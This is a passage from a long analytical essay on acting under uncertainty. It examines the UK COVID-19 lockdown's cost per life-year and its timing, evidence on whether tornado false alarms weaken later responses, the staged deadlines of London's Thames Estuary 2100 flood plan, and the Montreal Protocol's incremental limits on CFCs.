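The cost of each year of life saved depends heavily on how much of the fall the measures caused. The fall was worth about £230 billion. For a rough calculation, suppose all the measures together prevented 300,000 deaths and each person saved lived another ten years. If the measures caused the whole fall, each year of life cost about £77,000. If they caused only a third of it and the virus caused the rest, each year cost about £26,000. The health service normally pays no more than about £30,000 for a new medicine that gives a patient an extra year in good health. Neither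 estimate includes the costs that are hardest to price.

Lost schooling was one of the largest harms of the lockdowns. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that children had lost about a third of a normal school year's learning, with poorer children losing more. Schools in England stayed closed to most pupils until the summer, many pupils did not return until September, and schools closed again in January 2021. Closing schools would have been an obvious step against an influenza-like virus that spreads mainly among children. But COVID-19 rarely made children seriously ill, so they bore much of the harm from measures to protect older people.

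Other patients suffered too. In March 2026 the Inquiry found that the "stay at home" message may have led to thousands of deaths by discouraging people from seeking treatment, according to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*. The waiting list for hospital treatment in England grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to 7.77 million in September 2023. The lockdown did not cause all of this growth. Hospitals cancelled operations because they were full of COVID patients, and they would have been fuller without the lockdown.

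In 2020, the UK government estimated the total of these harms. It found that without any measures, COVID deaths alone would have taken more than three times as many years of healthy life as the virus and all the indirect harms together did in its main scenario. This comparison overstates the lockdown's benefit because it assumes that people would have carried on as normal through up to 1.5 million extra deaths, when they would have changed their behaviour. It would be more useful to compare the lockdown with what people would have done by themselves, but nobody has measured that difference well.

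The evidence on the harm done by lockdowns is still less complete than the evidence on deaths. By July 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page listed five reports, none of them on children or the economy.

### Lifting measures called temporary

On 19 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said Britain could turn the tide within 12 weeks. The last restrictions ended in 2022. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments had a strategy for leaving the lockdown when they entered it, and that none gave enough thought to a second wave.

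The lockdown reduced infections without making many people immune, so the virus could spread again once people met freely. Report 9 had warned of this. It suggested switching restrictions on when intensive care admissions rose above a set number and off when they fell below a lower one. It estimated that restrictions would be in force about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

Ministers adopted no such rule. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was risky. When cases rose in the autumn, the government delayed again, and a second national lockdown began on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks a short "circuit breaker" in late September or early October might have shortened that lockdown or avoided it. By then officials had tests, months of data and recent experience of the harm delay could do, so a lack of information partly explains the first delay but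 not the second.

They did better in 2021. England left its third lockdown in steps at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks for the effects of each step to show up in the data and one week to give people notice of the next. When the more infectious Delta variant spread, the government postponed the last step while more people were vaccinated. This was a *staged move* in reverse, and it was possible because the restrictions only had to last until enough people were vaccinated.

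### Could earlier, milder steps have avoided a lockdown?

The Inquiry says that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". That is an argument for taking milder measures sooner. The Inquiry is much less tentative in saying that the lockdown itself should have begun a week earlier, which is an argument for taking stricter measures sooner.

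Whether milder measures would have been enough depends on the same dispute over *R*. Starting earlier means fewer infections, but people must still reduce their contacts by the same proportion to stop the epidemic growing. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures must prevent two-thirds of those infections, whether there are a thousand cases or a hundred thousand. If Knock and colleagues are right that only the lockdown achieved this, milder steps in early March would have slowed the epidemic, but a lockdown would probably have followed. If Wood is right, the measures before 23 March had already achieved it, and taking them two weeks earlier might have made the lockdown unnecessary. Wood's analysis is therefore the strongest evidence for the Inquiry's hope that a lockdown could have been avoided, although Wood also criticises the model behind the Inquiry's best-known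 number.

Fewer infections do help in one way, because health workers can trace the contacts of a few hundred cases but not of many thousands. South Korea relied on mass testing and tracing and never imposed a national lockdown. Britain could not have copied this approach in March because it did not have enough tests. The *commitment deadline* for that option fell in January or February, when officials would have had to start expanding laboratories and hiring tracers for an epidemic that might not come.

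That would have cost very little compared with a lockdown, and much of the new capacity would have been useful in a later outbreak. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February 2020 a lost month. *Coronavirus*, a 2021 report by two House of Commons committees, ranked the early decisions on distancing and lockdown among the country's most important public health failures. In its March 2026 response, the UK government thanked Hallett for examining what went wrong and said it was acting on her work.

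## Tornado warnings: whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

In March 2020, British advisers worried that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Similarly, people who respond to a false alarm may ignore the next warning, which is a reason to set the trigger for warnings higher, as the flood example showed. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf effect" mostly in American tornado warnings, and they disagree about whether it exists.

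### Adding lost trust to the trigger

The town in the earlier example can spend £50,000 on a temporary barrier to prevent £800,000 of flood damage, so it should act when the chance of a flood is above 6.25%. Suppose that volunteers put up the barrier, and that after a false alarm some of them lose trust in the warnings and stay at home the next time, so the barrier prevents £80,000 less damage. The town suffers this loss only if another flood comes before people have forgotten the false alarm. If the chance of that is one in four, each false alarm costs the town an average of £20,000 in later flood damage, on top of the £50,000 for the barrier.

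The town bears this cost only when no flood comes, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. In thousands of pounds, acting is cheaper than doing nothing when

50 + 200*p* + 20(1 − *p*) < 1,000*p*, so 70 < 820*p*, so *p* > 8.5%.

The trigger depends on how soon the town will need its volunteers again:

| Chance of a real flood before people forget | Average cost of lost trust per false alarm | Trigger |
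|---|---|---|
| 1% | £800 | 6.3% |
| 25% | £20,000 | 8.5% |
| 100% | £80,000 | 14.8% |

A miss can damage trust too. If it also did £20,000 of harm in this way, the 8.5% trigger would fall to 8.3%.

If false alarms make people less likely to obey later warnings, it can be better to warn only at a much higher probability. In a model by Roulston and Smith, acting costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, so if everyone obeyed, it would be best to warn whenever the probability reached 1%. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about half of those warnings will be false, and in one version of the model only 40% of people obey them. Warning at 30% instead cuts the false share to 35% and raises obedience to 79%, which more than halves the average cost. But raising the threshold saves less than 5% when high-probability forecasts are rare and people ignore almost all warnings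 that are less than certain. Roulston and Smith had to assume how obedience falls as false alarms increase, because little was known about it.

### A large record of false alarms

Tornado warnings are a good case for studying whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The United States has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, and the National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each warning. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), put it at 74% over about five years. The ratio varies by county, so researchers can compare how people respond in places with more and fewer false alarms.

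The false alarm ratio has probably fallen a little since. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Service now aims for no more than 71% and met its target in 9 of the 12 years examined. About seven in ten warnings may therefore still be false.

Sheltering for one warning usually takes less than an hour, but the time adds up. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties, but since October 2007 forecasters have issued them for a smaller area along the storm's likely path.

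### Evidence for and against the effect

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, reports strong evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter compared tornado deaths and injuries in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Deaths are a better measure than people's memories, but Simmons and Sutter did not know who had sheltered. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons they did not measure.

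Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or warnings, usually within a month, and asked what each household had done. People were less likely to have acted in counties with higher false alarm ratios. The researchers estimated that if 60% of people would act in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county with a ratio 10 percentage points higher. The link was stronger for taking shelter in particular.

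The researchers rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. The false alarm ratio also varied only between the 17 places, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied whether false alarms affect behaviour by reducing trust. They found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. That warning was hypothetical, so the study did not test whether people would ignore a real one.

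The main evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore later tornado warnings comes from Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. They asked whether people had taken action after an earlier tornado alert, then matched the answers to five years of warnings in each person's county. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted.

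In the example where 60% of people would act, the margins of error in the surveys by Lim and colleagues allow for about 58% to 63% acting in a county with a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher. The range for Trainor and colleagues is about 52% to 58%. The two ranges barely meet, so Lim and colleagues did not simply fail to detect a small effect. But they relied on people's memories of events that could have been long past, and most of their counties had very high ratios. Their surveys therefore give little information about what would happen if false alarms became rare.

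Together, the studies suggest that false alarms have at most a modest effect on whether people act on tornado warnings. But even a modest effect could lead to deaths, and the casualty figures are a reason not to dismiss it.

The disagreement affects what forecasters should do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This reduced false alarms but also meant more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided to issue the warning. According to Bewley and colleagues, the Service has consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and for how far ahead it warns people. If false alarms do little to weaken people's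 response to later warnings, the Service may have given up too much detection and warning time to avoid them.

### Whether people notice false alarms

People greatly underestimate how many tornado warnings are false. Lim and colleagues found that people estimated, on average, that about 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the actual figure was about 87%. Around 30% of those surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms happened, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). Nearly two-thirds answered 1 or 2, although most of their areas had false alarm ratios above 50%.

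The public cannot easily learn the real figure because the Service does not announce when a warning was false or explain why. A tornado had also just struck near many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, which may have made warnings seem more reliable.

Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but the ratio people perceived did not. This is a problem for the usual explanation of the cry wolf effect, since people can hardly learn to distrust warnings because of false alarms they haven't noticed. Trainor and colleagues admit that part of the explanation is missing. People may copy neighbours who stay put without knowing how often the warnings are wrong.

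Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted on warnings. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found the opposite pattern among students in Nebraska.

People's statements about future warnings are even harder to interpret. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, but 44% said it would make them more critical and 38% said they would second-guess later warnings. Some people evidently agreed with statements on both sides. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. That is encouraging, but people who feel relieved may still fail to take shelter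 next time.

### Explaining a false alarm and giving the odds

People care about why a warning was wrong. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them suspected forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a faulty siren or a test. These differences suggest that explaining why a warning was wrong could help, although people's definitions did not reliably predict whether they took shelter.

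*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain why each false alarm happened. Mackie writes that if people understand the reason, their response to the next warning usually does not fall, though she distinguishes repeated false alarms from a single one. The advice is sensible, but the note is a short summary of other research and gives no figures for how much an explanation helps.

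Agencies could also tell people that they had a near miss, although the term is confusing. Mackie uses it for a dangerous event that came without a warning and happened to do no harm, while others use it for a tornado that forms but changes direction. Officials can truthfully say the danger was real if a tornado passed a few kilometres from a town. But when no tornado formed, calling the event a near miss could damage trust more than admitting the forecast was wrong.

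Giving probabilities has better experimental support. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads, using temperature forecasts and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. However, salting imaginary roads is much less frightening than facing a tornado, so people may respond differently to tornado warnings. In *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, Bolton and Katok (2018) note that numerical probabilities can improve decisions, but people still don't make the best decisions they could with them.

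Bewley and colleagues found that the US National Weather Service's parent agency does not assess whether its communication about tornado risk is effective, and recommended that it study how this communication affects what people do. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) describes more than 480 survey responses collected after tornadoes that year, which may provide some of this evidence. The responses cover, among other things, whether people trusted the information they received.

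### Threats that may produce one alarm in a generation

Lost trust matters less after a false alarm about a very rare catastrophe, because fewer alarms follow it. In the flood example, it hardly changed the trigger when the chance of another flood before people forgot was only 1%. Mackie's distinction between single and repeated false alarms also suggests that one mistake will do limited damage. Astronomers therefore have little reason to withhold a warning about a dangerous asteroid for fear that people will ignore the next warning thirty years later.

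After a false alarm, people may also stop trusting the same officials about other dangers. The 1976 swine flu programme damaged trust in public health officials, who still had to persuade people to accept other vaccines. To estimate the harm from lost trust, officials should ask how soon they will next need people to believe them about anything serious, which may be much sooner than the next catastrophe of the same kind.

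Responding to a rare catastrophe can also disrupt people's lives far more than spending an hour in a shelter. Tornado surveys cannot show how people react to a false alarm as disruptive as the evacuation on Guadeloupe. The surveys also cover households, whereas governments and legislatures decide whether to build a spacecraft or order a vaccine. Politicians who were blamed for one expensive false alarm may hesitate longer than the public would.

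Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 was frightening enough to be a closer comparison to a warning of catastrophe. Mackie cites research finding that people looked for more information and watched what others did, that some became fatalistic, and that some later had symptoms of traumatic stress. Someone sent the alert by mistake, so it is a poor guide to how people judge a forecast made in good faith that doesn't come true. But the false alarm still harmed people by distressing them, even if everyone would obey the next one.

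Forecasters who warn of unlikely catastrophes may be blamed for false alarms even if they give the odds. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers call the boy an alarmist because no wolf appears, although he never said that one would. If his 5% estimates are right, there is about an even chance that no wolf will appear after any of his first 13 warnings (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

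Forecasters can say in advance how they expect the probability to change, as the International Asteroid Warning Network did in its first warning about 2024 YR4. When the chance of impact fell below 1%, the network could point to a forecast that had come true.

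## London's flood defences: committing in stages

Rising seas will eventually make storm tides too high for London's flood defences, but nobody knows when. The city has had decades to act on this warning, whereas people have minutes to act on a tornado warning. If London builds a new barrier across the Thames too soon, it will spend billions of pounds long before it has to, perhaps on the wrong design. But if it waits until the existing barrier is clearly inadequate, the new one will come decades late.

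The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is meant to avoid both mistakes by committing to the work in stages. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012 and revised it in 2023.

### The barrier and the rising river

In 1953 a North Sea storm flooded the east coast of England and killed more than 300 people. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the Thames plan, notes that London's new defences then took 30 years to plan and build. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across 520 metres of river near Woolwich. It has operated since 1982, according to the IET, an engineering institution.

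According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the river walls upstream of the barrier are high enough for ordinary high tides, and the Agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would come over the walls. The barrier doesn't protect places downstream, so the walls there have to be high enough for storm tides as well.

Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to last until 2030 and to protect against a one-in-1,000-year flood, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*. The Environment Agency now expects it to last until 2070. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* quotes the Agency as crediting better maintenance and revised sea-level predictions.

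Those predictions vary widely. Carbon Brief cites Met Office modelling from 2012 that projected a sea-level rise in the area of 20 to 90 centimetres this century due to climate change. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a figure of 1.15 metres for a high-emissions future. Storms add to the uncertainty. REF's *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, describes an older estimate that a once-in-50-years flood would be 1.2 metres higher by 2100. More than half of that increase came from stormier weather, and only 33 centimetres from the rising sea.

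The Environment Agency's first review of the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014. At that rate it would rise another 33 centimetres between 2026 and 2100. The sea would have to rise much faster to reach the high projection, and 15 years of measurements cannot show whether it will.

### From a water level to a decision date

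Tim Reeder of the Environment Agency and Nicola Ranger of the London School of Economics describe the planners' approach. According to Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, the planners started from what the defences could withstand, not from a single forecast of the sea. The plan works in four steps:

1. Engineers find the water level at which each defence stops giving enough protection.
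2. They use the latest projections to estimate when the river will reach that level.
3. They subtract the time needed to plan, approve and build the replacement, which gives the latest date for a decision.
4. The Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the number of people on the floodplain, and updates the plan every ten.

The dates move earlier if the projected rise speeds up and later if it slows down, but the heights to which engineers must raise the defences stay the same. People who disagree about the sea level in 2100 can therefore agree on what to build when the river reaches a given level.

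For the Thames Barrier, the Agency expects storm tides to exceed what it can handle by 2070. It allows 30 years to design and build whatever comes next, so someone must choose by 2040:

2070 − 30 = 2040.

The 2012 plan set the decision for 2050, which left only 20 years. The Agency changed the date because it had decided that planning and approval would take longer, not because of sea levels.

The date also depends on how fast the sea rises. Suppose the barrier would become inadequate once the river had risen 40 centimetres above its level in 2020. At 8 millimetres a year, that would take 50 years, so the decision would again be due in 2040. At 10 millimetres a year, it would take 40 years, and the decision would be due in 2030. A rise only a quarter faster would halve the time left to decide, from 20 years to 10, because the new barrier would take just as long to build.

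### The current deadlines

| Deadline | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Owners raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30 to 60 cm |
| 2040 (previously 2050) | The Agency and its partners choose what will follow the present barrier |
| 2050 (previously 2065) | Owners raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | The upgraded or new barrier is working, and downstream walls are another 100 to 150 cm higher |
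| 2090 | Some upstream walls are another 50 cm higher |
| 2120 | A barrier with locks and a second set of gates is working |

The Environment Agency brought forward the deadlines for raising the upstream walls because the barrier is closing more often. If it closes too often, engineers don't have enough time to maintain it. Higher walls would let the Agency leave the gates open for more tides. The Agency's 2023 announcement attributed the earlier deadlines to accelerating sea-level rise. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says the sea is rising about as expected and attributes the change to heavier use of the barrier. Both may be right, since a small rise in the sea can push many more tides over the threshold for closing the barrier.

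The deadline for raising the downstream walls stayed at 2040, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* increased the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning had to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The Agency and its partners aim to have a plan for raising the walls by 2030, the last year that would leave enough time.

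### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues set out a general version of this method in 2013, called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first identify the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals. Then they list the measures that could replace it and work out how long each would last in different futures. They draw the results like a railway map, with measures as lines and transfer stations where planners can switch from one measure to another. A measure that looks cheap may turn out to have no transfer stations, so planners who choose it have to start again when it stops working.

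The method is for what planners call *deep uncertainty*. Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty* defines this as a situation where experts don't know, or cannot agree on, matters such as which model of the future is right. The cost-loss rule needs a probability. With a pathway, planners can put off much of the argument about that probability, but they can't avoid it altogether. Planners who rely on a date of 2070 have still judged that the chance of needing the barrier in 2055 is small enough to accept.

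Planners have kept four options open on the Thames. Engineers could build a new barrier with one set of gates at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, both downstream of the present one. They could instead upgrade the present barrier, either at once or after creating four areas of marsh to store floodwater. The four options have very similar costs and benefits. Locks and a second set of gates would cost too much to justify on current projections, but engineers could add them at any of the sites as a last stage, when rising seas make them necessary.

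### What each kind of move costs

| Kind of move | Example on the Thames | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Maintaining the walls and gates | £450 million for a programme that began in 2015 |
| Reversible | Closing the gates for one tide | Wear on the gates and delays to ships |
| Option-preserving | Reserving land for a new barrier | Part of the £16.2 billion total, with no separate figure |
| Full commitment | Building a new barrier | £6–9 billion in earlier estimates, at least £20 billion in the latest |

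Maintenance is worth paying for even if the sea rises slowly, because London already needs its defences. The £450 million figure comes from the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*. Better tide forecasts are also worthwhile however fast the sea rises. The Agency sometimes closes the barrier as a precaution against tides that would not have flooded London, and it wants to use better forecasts to reduce these false alarms by 2030.

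Closing the gates once is reversible, since they open again after the tide, but repeated closures are less so because each one adds wear and takes time from maintenance. The Agency now closes the barrier during river floods to keep the tide out and leave room for the river's water, but from 2035 it plans to stop doing this for smaller floods. It could resume these closures if stopping proved a mistake, but that would not undo the damage to any homes in west London that had flooded in the meantime.

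Reserving land lets the Agency commit in stages while keeping its options open. It has identified areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, and will need only part of them. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for every option, because demand for land along the estuary is high and a housing estate could rule one out for good. The first stage of the 1976 swine flu vaccine programme would have taken most of the money, but land should account for a much smaller share of the cost of a barrier.

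At an interest rate of 3.5%, delaying a £20 billion barrier by one year is worth about £700 million, which would pay for a great deal of land, design and repairs. But the delay is worth this only while the present barrier works.

### When the signal comes too late

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that they think this because the gates have been used more than anyone expected, and that a replacement could take up to 30 years to build. Caroline Douglass, who runs the Agency's flood work, responded that the Agency was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

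The plan's own method shows how serious this would be:

| New barrier needed by | Time allowed | Latest date to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 30 years | 2040 |
| 2060 | 30 years | 2030 |
| 2050 | 30 years | 2020 |

If the earliest date is right, the deadline for committing passed before anyone announced it, and the Agency's target of securing the land by 2050 is far too late.

The officials were anonymous and 30 years is the longest estimate, so the 2020 date may be too pessimistic. But other evidence supports the earlier range. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes the sea-level scientist Ivan Haigh, who was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060. That depended on the Agency no longer closing it for river floods, forecasting tides better and raising London's walls.

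The 2070 date depends on the height of storm tides, while the officials' dates depend on wear. Planners who monitor mainly sea levels can miss a limit that arrives sooner. The Agency's guidance sets a maximum of 50 closures a year, and the Financial Times reported that closures were likely to reach that number by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Ending closures for river floods should help, since they made up 38 of the 43 closures in 2013–14 up to 18 February, but it won't stop the growth in closures for high tides.

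The Environment Agency noticed part of the problem. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* records that its 2021 review found a need to understand closures better. In 2023 the Agency brought the upstream deadline forward but did not change the 2070 date.

One reply is to shorten the lead time. The barrier began operating 29 years after the 1953 flood, but construction took only the last eight, from 1974. If planning and approval again take most of the time, the Agency could start them by 2030 without committing to build, as in an asteroid mission with exit points. If construction then took ten years, the Agency could wait until 2050 to decide whether to build and still have a barrier by 2060. It already plans to review its options by 2030. Choosing one then would be safer than waiting until 2040. Some design work would be wasted if the choice came too early, but a late choice could leave London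 relying on a worn-out barrier for a decade or more.

### Other ways that staging can fail

Small steps can make people feel safer than they are. Today in the Markets reports experts' view that people have forgotten how vulnerable London is because the barrier has worked so well. In the 1970s and 1980s, sirens, posters and television advertisements reminded them of the danger. Today in the Markets also cites a review for the mayor, which found that only 9 of the 126 kilometres of defences upstream of the barrier would still be high enough after 2050.

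Planning rules can partly make up for this. The Agency has opposed ground-floor homes near the barrier, which limits the harm if the defences fail. Flood Re, a scheme that keeps insurance premiums down for homes at risk of flooding, is due to end in 2039. Insurance prices may then also make people more aware of the risk, but people who bought their homes while the barrier seemed permanent would have to pay the higher premiums.

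Early spending can create pressure to carry on, as Sencer and Millar thought President Ford's launch of the swine flu programme had done. On the Thames, people could cite the money already spent on the old barrier as a reason to upgrade it, though only its present condition and future costs should count. So far the Agency has been willing to change course. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the 2023 review found that the other options were now about as good, the Agency put them all back under consideration. But it had not yet spent much on either favourite, and changing course will be harder once it has bought land and hired designers.

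The rising price could instead stop the plan halfway. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts all the work from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement for the barrier, at £16.2 billion, which is less than the officials' new figure for the barrier alone. The government's usual flood grant won't cover even the lower sum, and Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports that there is still no arrangement for paying the £20 billion. Taking cheap early steps makes sense only if somebody will pay for the expensive one when it is due.

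Some steps also cannot be divided. A half-built barrier does not keep out the water, so the city must eventually pay for a whole one. Preparation and later additions, such as locks, can still be done in stages.

The upstream walls can be raised one stretch at a time, but the order matters because the Agency has to close the barrier whenever a tide would come over the lowest stretch. Raising 125 of the 126 kilometres might not prevent a single closure if the remaining kilometre was the lowest. It makes sense to raise the lowest stretches first, so that each one finished lets the Agency leave the gates open for slightly higher tides. This requires the cooperation of many riverside landowners, and Rosanes reports that some people inside the Agency doubt it is feasible. In part of London, an Act of 1879 allows the Agency to do the work itself instead and charge the owners.

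## The precautionary principle and the ozone treaty

The Thames plan starts with modest steps and sets dates for reviewing them. Governments took the same approach to a global threat in 1987, when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit a group of chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. People often cite the treaty as a success for the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a serious threat can justify action before anyone has proved it. Critics argue that the principle is either empty or self-contradictory. Ozone is a good case for testing their arguments because governments had to make several different choices about it.

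### Acting before anyone knew the cause

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and barely toxic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that this stability would let them drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then react with ozone in two steps:

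Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, then ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reactions that break down ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

Governments acted before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. They started with spray cans, which were the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to change. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most aerosols, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. This was close to a no-regret move, because other propellants were cheaper, though many were flammable. Refrigerators were harder to change, and governments did little about them for nearly a decade.

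Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone if emissions continued. It raised the estimate to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Anyone waiting for the science to settle would have seen the case for action weaken between 1979 and 1984.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had thinned by about a third each October. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Scientists proposed three explanations for the hole: chlorine from CFCs, solar activity, and a change in the winds.

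On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Aircraft over Antarctica were still collecting the measurements that would link the ozone hole to chlorine, and the scientists announced their first results two weeks later. The negotiators had left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it, and relied on the 1974 theory and long-range forecasts.

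### Modest cuts with a date for review

The first limits on CFCs were much weaker than the later ones:

| Meeting | Limits for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase above 1986 levels from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | An end to CFCs by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | An end to CFCs by 1996 |

Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years.

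The 50% cut agreed in 1987 could not have solved the problem, because CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, would still have built up in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 1990 that emissions of the gas would have to fall by 75–85% just to stop its concentration rising. Natural processes were removing only 15–25% as much of it each year as people were adding.

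The treaty required experts to reassess the science, technology and economics at least every four years, starting in 1990. If the members could not reach a consensus on tighter limits, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals could impose them. The new limits then bound every member without further ratification. Only adding new chemicals required a separate amendment.

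This made the 1987 limits a first step that governments could tighten later. By the time of the London meeting, scientists had linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine and found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had announced that it would stop making them. The 1987 limits had probably made later cuts cheaper by giving companies a reason to develop substitutes. However, nobody could remove the CFCs that escaped while governments waited to tighten the limits. The approach worked because the harm built up over decades, whereas a government facing a fast-spreading virus has much less time to correct a first response that is too weak.

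### How far cost-benefit analysis supported the treaty

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures the cost-loss ratio is 21/3,600, or about 0.6%, so the treaty was worth its cost if there was even a 1% chance that the forecasts were right. The EPA also estimated that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion if it alone made the cuts, which gives a ratio of 1.5%.

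These benefits were far from certain. Most of the deaths would have occurred in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries, so the total depended on how much weight analysts gave to the distant future. At an interest rate of 5%, a benefit of $1 trillion in a hundred years is worth only about $7.6 billion today. The EPA also assumed that CFC use would keep growing without a treaty. But even if the benefits were only a tenth of the EPA's estimate, a 6% chance that the forecasts were right would have been enough to justify the treaty.

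Later estimates also suggest that the treaty was well worth its cost. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody had those figures in 1987, so they are evidence about the treaty's outcome rather than the quality of the decision to adopt it.

An American official could therefore have supported the treaty on expected costs alone, without invoking a precautionary principle. That argument would have been weaker in 1984, when the forecast ozone loss was only 2–4%, and no analyst could have included the Antarctic hole before anyone had thought of it. The ozone case is strong evidence against waiting for proof, but much weaker evidence that governments need a precautionary principle in addition to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since analysts can account for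 an unproven theory by assigning it a probability.

### Weak and strong versions

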